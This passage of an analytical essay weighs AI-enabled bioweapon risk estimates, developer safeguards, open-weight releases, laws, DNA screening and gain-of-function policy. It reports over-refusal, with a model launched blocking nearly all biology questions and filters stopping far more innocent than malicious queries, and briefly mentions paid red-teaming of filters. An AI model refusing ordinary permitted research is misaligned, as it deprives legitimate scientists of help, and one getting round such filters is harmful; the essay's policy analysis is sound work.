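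He estimates the first four separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and for everyone else. For the biologists, the calculation without further AI assistance is:

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million × 0.20 ≈ 0.12% a year

The first three numbers give about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.006 attempts a year, or about one every 166 years. One release in five would become an epidemic.

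The AI-assisted case assumes a trial has found that AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus within three months by 10 percentage points, and enables novices to write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. It also assumes that developers and governments add no new safeguards. The Massachusetts trial found no sign of a 10-point gain on its easier tasks, although its 95% interval just reached that size. The table gives Righetti's inputs before and after the change, with the product for each group in the last row.

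| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

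Without AI assistance, biologists account for about 70 per cent of the risk in this model, even though science graduates outnumber them by more than 130 to 1. This is consistent with the views of most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed, who worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. With AI assistance, the risk from biologists doubles, but their share of the total falls to less than a fifth, and science graduates account for more than 60 per cent. So people who worry about experts and people who worry about novices could both accept this model and disagree only about how much AI will help.

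The products add up to about 0.17 per cent before the change and 1.4 per cent after it, compared with Righetti's published totals of 0.15 and about 1.0 per cent. His totals come from simulations that draw each input at random from a range of values, so they need not equal the product of the central estimates. Part of the difference also comes from operational success, which is 33 per cent for the two larger groups in his opening summary but 26 per cent in the later tables. The row for operational success is labelled as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the detailed discussion presents the figures as success rates, which fits the published totals much better.

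### The part that motive plays in the increase

In Righetti's model, AI makes people more capable and also doubles the attempt rate for science graduates and for everyone else. Righetti reasons that more people will try something once they hear that AI makes it feasible. Without that assumption, the estimated risk with AI would be about 0.8 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent. Nearly half of the increase in risk therefore comes from a judgement about motive that no laboratory trial could test.

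Righetti's assumption that AI would strengthen motive is reasonable, since the abandoned plots Binder describes suggest that difficulty deters people, but the assumed size of the effect is a guess. The effect could be smaller if the people AI makes capable of a biological attack still prefer to use a gun.

When capability and motive rise together, their effects multiply. In Righetti's simulations, raising only the science graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their attempt rate to one per million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both brings the figure above 100,000. Keeping people from wanting to attack would therefore prevent more deaths as the weapon gets easier to make.

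The base rate of attempts is very uncertain, and Righetti's lowest and highest figures for it differ by a factor of five million. He got about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year from past cases, and 0.1 per million people from a comparison with plots to kill American presidents. Starting from the number of people with certain extreme beliefs gave a figure as low as 0.00002, while some forecasts in a survey were as high as 100. He settled on 0.03 for science graduates and gave the survey little weight, because some answers seemed unreasonably high to him and he suspected that people had misread the question.

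The ranges around the totals are correspondingly wide. Righetti's 90 per cent range is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year without the added AI capability and 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. Over ten years, the second range implies a 1.5 to 75 per cent chance of at least one such epidemic. The two ranges overlap a good deal, so an optimistic estimate of the risk with the added capability could be lower than a pessimistic estimate of the risk today.

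Expected deaths vary even more. Righetti's central estimates are 2,000 a year before the change and 14,000 after it. These are medians, so half of the simulations gave higher figures. The average matters more for a decision about expected harm, and it is much higher because a few simulations produce enormous epidemics. If the results follow the lopsided bell curve that Righetti assumes for most of his inputs, the average would be roughly four times the median, or about 8,000 deaths a year before the change and 58,000 after it. His headline figures therefore understate expected deaths, even if every input is right.

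### What other forecasters think

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Righetti chose experts with different views, including Kathleen Vogel, who considers AI's use in weapons development a remote prospect. The reviewers' median was 0.1 per cent a year without the new AI capabilities and 0.6 per cent with them, somewhat lower than his. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had read a draft with his reasoning and numbers before they answered. Some also gave ranges for individual inputs that did not overlap.

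*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a larger 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk in 2028. They had not seen Righetti's estimates. The median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities. Models have probably reached one of these, matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, because they now far outscore individual experts on such tests, but the higher forecast also depended on the others.

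The institute's later survey, which accompanied the Massachusetts trial, is the closest thing to an update. Its final median forecast for 2028 was 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues report that the 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately were less worried to begin with, and that their median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent after they learned the results. The forecasts also converged once forecasters had seen the results and each other's predictions. The median forecast would be 1.3 per cent if half of novices succeeded at the core tasks in a future trial.

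| Source | Event | Lower-capability case | Higher-capability case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone actor's epidemic, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% | 0.7% if AI raises novices' success fivefold |

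All the forecasts are low, and all rise several-fold if AI becomes much more helpful. But they cover different events. Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and neither of the institute's surveys was limited to lone actors. Righetti covers only deliberate attacks by lone actors, but he counts much smaller epidemics. The sources are also not independent, because Righetti used the institute's 2025 survey to choose some of his inputs.

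Forecasters were not especially worried about biology before the recent advances in AI. In a tournament in 2022, 169 forecasters considered it less likely than either AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

### Whether to put a number on it

Critics object that such figures make guesses look like measurements. A reader who sees "1.05 per cent" may forget that it depends on an attempt rate that the evidence leaves uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Peppin, Hooker and their colleagues argue that a confident answer about AI and biological risk needs both a sound theory of how harm would happen and a robust way of testing it. Righetti's model offers the theory, but most of its inputs have never been robustly tested.

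The historical record will not be long enough to test estimates of the annual risk any time soon. If the true risk were 0.15 per cent a year, there would be a 96 per cent chance of 25 years without an epidemic of this kind. If it were 1.4 per cent, the top of Righetti's range, the chance would still be 70 per cent. Experts who use similar methods can also reach very different answers, as Bunn and Mueller did on nuclear terrorism. People are bad at telling a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, even when they use a formula.

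Righetti accepts most of this, but replies that companies and governments will have to decide under uncertainty that no analysis can remove, and that a structured estimate makes that uncertainty explicit. Any decision they make also implies an estimate of the risk. A company that releases a capable model without safeguards acts as though the expected harm is smaller than the cost of the safeguards. Writing out the inputs at least lets critics identify which one they think is wrong. Someone who thinks the attempt rate is ten times too high can change it and see the estimated risk fall by a factor of ten, which is harder to do with a statement that the danger is "serious" or "remote".

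Amodei would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible, but he fears the risk that builds up across millions of people over a few years. His fear could be justified if the annual risk is 1 per cent, which comes to almost 10 per cent over a decade, but an annual risk of 0.01 per cent would come to only 0.1 per cent over the same period. Because he doesn't give even a rough number, it is difficult to know whether he and his critics disagree.

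Some decisions need a more precise estimate than others. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in his AI-assisted case at about 100 billion dollars, using the American government's figure for the value of a life. A safeguard that removed half of that added risk for 1 billion dollars a year would be worth having unless his estimate were more than about 50 times too high. If the safeguard cost 40 billion dollars a year, an estimate a third too high would be enough to reverse the decision, and none of the evidence on motive is accurate to within a third.

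## Restricting access to capable AI models

A government that suspects a brilliant chemist of planning an attack can watch or arrest him, but it can't take away what he knows. Access to an AI model is easier to take away, because a developer that runs the model itself can refuse a question or close an account.

A developer can also withhold a model's help in one subject but not others. Anthropic's Claude Fable models write software for customers but won't answer those customers' virology questions. A drug that made people better at designing vaccines, by contrast, would presumably make them better at designing pathogens. Access to a model can also end suddenly. According to notices on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and the company restored access for a set of US organisations after export controls ended.

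Closing a user's account doesn't erase what they have already learned. Developers also have to recognise a dangerous question or a dangerous person, and a would-be attacker unknown to the police looks like any other customer. Developers therefore tend to restrict a few subjects for everyone and make exceptions for people who can show a good reason for access.

### The layers of protection

Developers can leave hazardous material out of a model's training text so that the model has less dangerous information to reveal. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* promises filters for particular harms in future models. Filtering out material on dangerous pathogens is difficult because much of it also covers how to treat the infections they cause.

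Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests. A model trained only to refuse would turn away too many ordinary users, so Reflection rewarded Beam both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The two aims still conflicted. In one stage of training, Beam's performance improved by 8.3 per cent on harmful requests and fell by 10.5 per cent on harmless ones. The next stage reversed about half of the improvement on harmful requests and nearly all of the decline on harmless ones.

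Classifiers are automated filters, smaller AI systems that check a model's questions and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company writes rules separating allowed from restricted biology, asks experts to comment on the rules, and trains the classifier on examples based on them. When the classifier detected a restricted request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answered instead.

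Developers also monitor accounts. Anthropic keeps conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and is building a system that runs the same automated checks on data the customer stores. To test its filters, it pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new general method of getting past them. On average, more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

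Developers exempt some people from the filters after checking their identity. Anthropic also reviews each organisation's security, and since November 2025 it has exempted individual employees who need access at large organisations, rather than the whole organisation. Developers also guard the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it doesn't make that claim about sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

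### The "cannot rule out" standard

Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Before the release, it gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42 and those with Opus 4 scored 63. The Opus 4 score was about 2.5 times the internet-only score, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic gives as the threshold for stronger safeguards. That threshold is well below the fivefold figure that Ho and Berg criticised. Everyone who used Opus 4 made critical errors.

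On those figures, Opus 4 passed. But an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 per cent, which falls within the range Anthropic reports for Opus 4, 63 per cent plus or minus 13 points. Sonnet 4's range, 31 to 53 per cent, was entirely below 70. Specialists who questioned the models for three days also thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the need for stronger safeguards for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

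OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out such help.

This standard reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring a developer to show that a model is safe before leaving the protection off. As a result, Anthropic now gives the stronger safeguards to any model that cheap automated tests show is about as capable as Opus 4 or better. It saves the expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards.

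One objection to this standard, and to Zhang and colleagues' demand for proof of safety, is that no capable model could ever pass. Anthropic says it remains uncertain partly because nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be and experts disagree about tacit knowledge. Neither is likely to change soon. If every capable model fails, a developer learns nothing about a particular model from the test.

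The standard also ignores the size of the risk. A company that can't rule out a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe would use the same words as one that can't rule out a 1 in 10 million chance, though the first probably shouldn't release its model and the second could reasonably do very little. Anthropic states its own estimate in words, calling its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

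A third objection is that the company decides when to apply the standard. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its higher threshold, which covers help with new weapons. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company that unsure does not seem able to rule the danger out. Anthropic seems to treat the lower threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out the danger, but the higher one only when the danger is more likely than not, even though a mistake there would have worse consequences.

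These objections matter less for a narrow filter that a developer can soon remove. The broader a restriction is and the longer it lasts, the more the developer owes its users an estimate of the risk, even a rough one.

### Fable for the public, Mythos for approved users

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions, including many plainly harmless ones, rather than delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the filters. In August, it narrowed the restrictions, which cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. People could then ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, but they still could not get its help with professional research in virology, toxicology or molecular design.

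Working biologists had to wait longer for the more capable models. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but limited those in biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus models. By then, the company had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists that it was developing with the US government. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to a set of US organisations and that Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government.

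The newest versions came out on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. For approved organisations, the programme replaces the biology filters with ones designed for professional research and keeps the other safeguards.

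OpenAI described an equivalent in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, which was to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model. Both schemes rest on the idea that a filter can't reliably infer a person's purpose from a question, so someone outside the conversation has to establish who is asking and why. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Similarly, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse.

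### Evidence on what safeguards do

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests refusals with 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Reflection ran it on 13 open-weight models, including its own, Beam. The best model refused 77.1 per cent of the high-risk requests and Beam came second with 64.6 per cent, but ten of the 13 refused 35.9 per cent or less. All 13, including the two that refused the most high-risk requests, answered at least 97 per cent of the harmless ones. Most of the developers could therefore probably make their models refuse many more high-risk requests, if they tried, and still answer nearly all the harmless ones.

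That result is less encouraging for ordinary users than it looks, because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose people ask 10 million biology questions, 100 of them malicious, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It would stop 95 malicious questions and about 100,000 innocent ones, or more than 1,000 innocent for each malicious. If the developer reduced the false alarms by 85 per cent, as Anthropic did for biology diversions as a whole, the filter would still block about 158 innocent questions for each malicious one.

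BioTIER also uses single questions, so it doesn't show what a persistent user could learn over weeks, and it doesn't measure whether the answers would be correct or useful. Beam managed the trade-off less well in Reflection's own conversational test, which covers many kinds of harm over several turns. It refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

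No public evidence shows that these safeguards have prevented an attack, and it is hard to imagine what such evidence would look like when attacks are so rare. Anthropic's five cases of September 2026 are a partial substitute, because safeguards limited one of the scientists to weaker models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the experts' median estimate of the annual risk with more capable models was 1.5 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept such models proprietary and well protected and governments also required checks on DNA orders. That estimate is an informed opinion about both measures together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI safeguards.

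### What legitimate researchers lose

Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Fable 5's launch drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers because the model diverted questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The complaint had some force, because Anthropic was advertising the model's value for drug discovery while keeping most drug developers from using it for that purpose.

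Restricting access to capable models can deprive researchers of substantial benefits. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many medicines, and sent the designs to outside laboratories for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that typically work with ordinary methods.

However, a scientist without access to Mythos can often use the next-best model, so the fair comparison is between the two. In a later protein-design test, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 per cent. A biologist who had to use Opus would lose little on this task, provided that its filters allowed the work. Withholding the best model also prevents little harm if the next one is almost as good and less well protected.

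Access is also very unequal. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's filters, while a few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting users of the government version. That version runs on classified American networks, and Anthropic was willing to provide it without the filters to any authorised user, although millions of people hold the necessary security clearances. A large company can complete a security review that a three-person laboratory might not manage. Even the discounted subscriptions required a principal investigator, or someone of equivalent rank, at an academic or nonprofit institution.

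Access depends on a researcher's country as much as on their institution. Mythos 5.1 went first to American organisations, and Anthropic doesn't offer any of its models in some regions. A virologist in one of those regions may be working on an outbreak that will later reach the United States. If the best tools for designing medicines stay in rich countries, poorer countries will depend on others for protection, as they did for Covid vaccines.

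### Whether to reserve the best models for trusted researchers

Righetti's estimates show the appeal of Andrew Weber's proposal to reserve such capable models for trusted researchers. In Righetti's AI-assisted case, 20 million science graduates make 1.2 serious attempts a year and 200 million other people make four. At his rate of 0.3 attempts per million people a year, 10,000 approved biologists would make 0.003 attempts a year, or one in more than 300 years. Even if vetting excluded no dangerous people, giving the strongest biological help to far fewer people would remove almost all opportunities for lone actors to misuse it.

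Most people would also give up very little. An accountant doesn't need an AI model's help with advanced virology, and ordinary patients have been able to get answers to most medical questions since August. The restrictions would burden perhaps a few hundred thousand scientists, whom a well-run programme could approve for access.

The main counterargument is that vetting checks credentials better than motives. An army microbiologist such as Bruce Ivins would have been a strong applicant, and a state seeking the model for a weapons programme could apply through a respectable institute. Approved scientists are also the people most able to carry out a plan, so one wrong approval would matter more than one ordinary user evading the restrictions. Righetti's rates exclude states, so the tiny figure for approved biologists doesn't resolve this objection.

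Anthropic and OpenAI decide which research is beneficial, and a scientist they reject may have no independent body to appeal to. The US government could provide one, but it might also use the programme to favour American companies over foreign competitors. Approval would be easier to defend with published criteria, quick decisions, a right of appeal and places for institutions in poorer countries.

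The balance still favours restricting the small part of biology that helps most with weapons, at least while the strongest model is much better than the alternatives. It is against keeping professional biologists in general away from the best models for long. Fenton's objection to Persson and Savulescu applies here, because delaying medicine and defence also harms people.

### Open-weight models and the marginal-risk test

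Anthropic can restrict access to Mythos because it has not released the model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release, so restrictions on closed models matter less as open-weight models approach them in capability.

Open-weight models may catch up quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used general benchmark scores, which don't measure biology, so the lag in biology could be shorter or much longer. If it were also three months, anyone could have downloaded a model with Fable 5's biological ability by September 2026, before most life scientists could apply for the restricted version. A developer could correct a bad filter in that time, but a country would need longer to build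 a vaccine factory.

Companies may also shorten the lag through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic added measures against distillation in Fable 5.1, partly because someone could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards.

Reflection argues that open weights let outside researchers inspect and test the models, and benefit many people instead of a few. The argument is strongest for scientists whom the closed programmes exclude. A laboratory in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve can download Beam and run it on its own computers, without sending unpublished research to a foreign company.

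To decide whether Beam was safe to release, Reflection assessed its marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available. Reflection rates a model's effect as "Limited" if, compared with similar open-weight models, it neither materially shifts the balance between attack and defence nor materially expands the threat. Beam received that rating for biological weapons. It ranked eighth of 13 on two general tests of biological knowledge, and although it tied for third in virology, its score there was within the range of existing models.

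Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific education and at most an undergraduate education in another subject. They had five hours to write a plan for making a known pandemic virus, using only an AI model. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

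The difference was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial couldn't establish that. No group worked with only the internet, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift. Ten people are also too few to rule out rare successes. If one Beam user in ten could write a good plan, a group of ten would still produce no good plan about 35 per cent of the time. A success rate far below one in ten would matter for a model that millions of people can download.

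The test is reasonable when a new model closely resembles several that are already available. Blocking Beam alone would do little to stop an attacker who could use Kimi K3, and it would deprive researchers of a model with better refusals. But every developer can pass the test while the total risk remains high. If five similar models are available, each adds almost no risk beyond the other four, but withdrawing all five, if that were possible, would greatly reduce the risk. The test would clearly count against a release only when the developer is the first to reach a new level of ability. Once that model is released, it becomes part of the baseline for everyone else.

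Anthropic's risk report partly corrects this. Besides the marginal risk of the company's own models, it estimates the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The equivalent for an open-weight developer would be to estimate how dangerous the world would be if everyone released models like Beam. Reflection's comparison with its competitors doesn't include that estimate.

### What the law requires

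California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts an AI model's expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

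New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026) reports that developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It puts the maximum fine for a first violation at a million dollars, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

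The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act includes help with biological weapons among those risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

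None of these laws lists which biology questions a model must refuse or which scientists may use an unrestricted one. California and New York largely let developers choose their own danger thresholds, so a company could comply with both states' laws by faithfully following a weak framework. Both states require a published safety framework only from companies that earn more than 500 million dollars a year, so a young company can release a very capable open-weight model without publishing one. The European rules have no such limit. They excuse open-source developers from some paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

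## Controls on materials, biological data and publication

Even with an AI model's help, an attacker eventually needs a biological sample or synthetic DNA, equipment, and somewhere to work. Most of these come from a person or company that can refuse to supply them. Controls on materials can therefore still work after controls on advice have failed, for example because someone has released a capable open-weight model. They would also apply to people with enhanced minds, whom no software filter could restrict, because suppliers can turn away unlicensed buyers however intelligent they are.

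But a more capable person may also be better at planning around controls. Righetti's model gives a rough estimate of this effect. In his AI-assisted case, 67 per cent of capable biologists and 33 per cent of other capable people get past the police and other practical obstacles. If AI also raised the figure for other capable people to 67 per cent, the model's annual probability of an epidemic would rise from about 1.4 to about 2.5 per cent.

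That is a large increase, yet the obstacles would still stop a third of capable attackers. Planning also requires information about the controls, which governments and suppliers can keep secret. A failed attempt can alert the police, so an attacker may get few chances to learn from mistakes.

### Licences for agents and laboratories

Licensing is meant to restrict listed pathogens and toxins to laboratories the government knows about and people it has checked. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program requires publicly and privately funded laboratories to register if they hold listed agents. Officials inspect the laboratories, and the FBI checks the people who will have access to the agents. Congress first regulated transfers of such agents in 1996 and extended the rules to possession in 2002, after the anthrax letters.

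Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires laboratories to notify the Home Office before they keep or use listed pathogens and toxins. The police can inspect their security and ask who has access. The European Union has binding rules on protecting laboratory workers and on exporting listed pathogens and related equipment, but member states make most decisions about who may hold them. Denmark, for example, requires a licence.

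These rules do more to stop outsiders than insiders. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, someone whose job was to work with anthrax sent the anthrax letters. Greater intelligence wouldn't help an outsider get a licence, but advances in making DNA could reduce the need for an existing sample of a pathogen, so governments have also begun to look at DNA orders.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

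Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies. Companies that screen orders check whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists showed they could make a virus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily.

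The US government later required recipients of its life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from providers that met the standards of a federal screening framework. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, describes these rules on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace them.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must then screen orders through a verified system, check their customers' identity, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that make DNA must block jobs that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. One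 researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which may lose federal funding for up to five years.

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The main change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will now set standards and verify the screening systems. This is an improvement because a company may believe that its system works without having tested it against a realistic order.

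The policy binds recipients of federal life sciences funding and, through them, their suppliers. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bipartisan bills into a law covering every supplier in the American market. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories of a letter calling for such a law include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

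Both industries have something to gain from mandatory screening. AI companies may face less pressure to restrict their models if someone else checks the DNA, and manufacturers that already pay for screening would no longer compete with firms that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) includes regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks. This risk is a reason for public officials to write the standards, but it doesn't weaken the case for having them.

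The European Commission proposed a biotechnology law in December 2025. It includes screening of synthetic DNA, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026), but does not appear to have become law yet. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. Hopkins thinks American requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell to American customers.

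*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers.

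Another of its targets, meant to address the worry about clever planning, is that public information should not let an attacker work out which companies might let an order through. If 80 per cent of companies screened, an attacker who chose one at random would have an 80 per cent chance of facing a check on the first order. The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether screening works, so the government's own tests matter more.

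### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or more contagious, often to learn how it might evolve or how to make a vaccine against it. Oversight is meant to prevent experiments whose risks outweigh their benefits. By preventing these experiments, it can also limit the information available to AI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes an American policy from 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the order published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he accused the previous administration of too little oversight. The order suspended federal funding for work that might be dangerous gain-of-function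 research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

They missed the deadline. The geneticist Bryce Nickels, who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the American magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

The United States Government (2026) now refuses to fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread and making a vaccine less effective. If a project might lead to one of them, a new national review body must first confirm that the ban doesn't cover it.

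Scientists assess their own proposals and certify the result in writing. Their institutions must have a review committee of at least five experts, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that declare a project free of concern. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report such work can mean losing federal funding for up to five years.

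Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new rules depend on the possible consequences of the research. They can cover an agent that nobody thought to list, but they give scientists less certainty about what is allowed. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation found the wording vague. Their criticism has merit, because the policy allows potentially dangerous research after review but defines the safety plan it requires as "not a plan" for allowing such research.

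The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, says the ban's categories are broad and that shutting down the research they cover would impede the response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. That would reduce accidents but do less to prevent misuse of the published results. How much useful research the ban prevents will depend on how the review body interprets "substantial risk".

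Delay also has drawbacks. Under NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects were to stay on hold until the agency had issued its own guidance, due in November, and the review body existed. Some had already waited more than a year. NIH (2026) has also proposed a wider biosafety policy covering all biohazards and took comments on it until October.

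The funding ban doesn't apply to private research. The United States Government encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight and acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law. Binding rules on genetically modified organisms require European and British laboratories to assess risks and contain the work. Those rules are mainly about accidents, and research funders usually raise the question of deliberate misuse.

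### Data for specialised models

Chan and colleagues point out that biological design tools cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request as a chatbot can. Developers therefore rely more on controlling access to a model and its training data. Evo 2's developers, for example, trained it on about nine trillion units of DNA but left out viruses known to infect people. Later research showed that this exclusion gave only partial protection.

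*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that experts are particularly worried about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of safeguards, proposes tiers of access, with the most sensitive data available only to legitimate scientists. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Guerra is more concerned about open academic data than about data from drug companies, which already keep much of theirs private.

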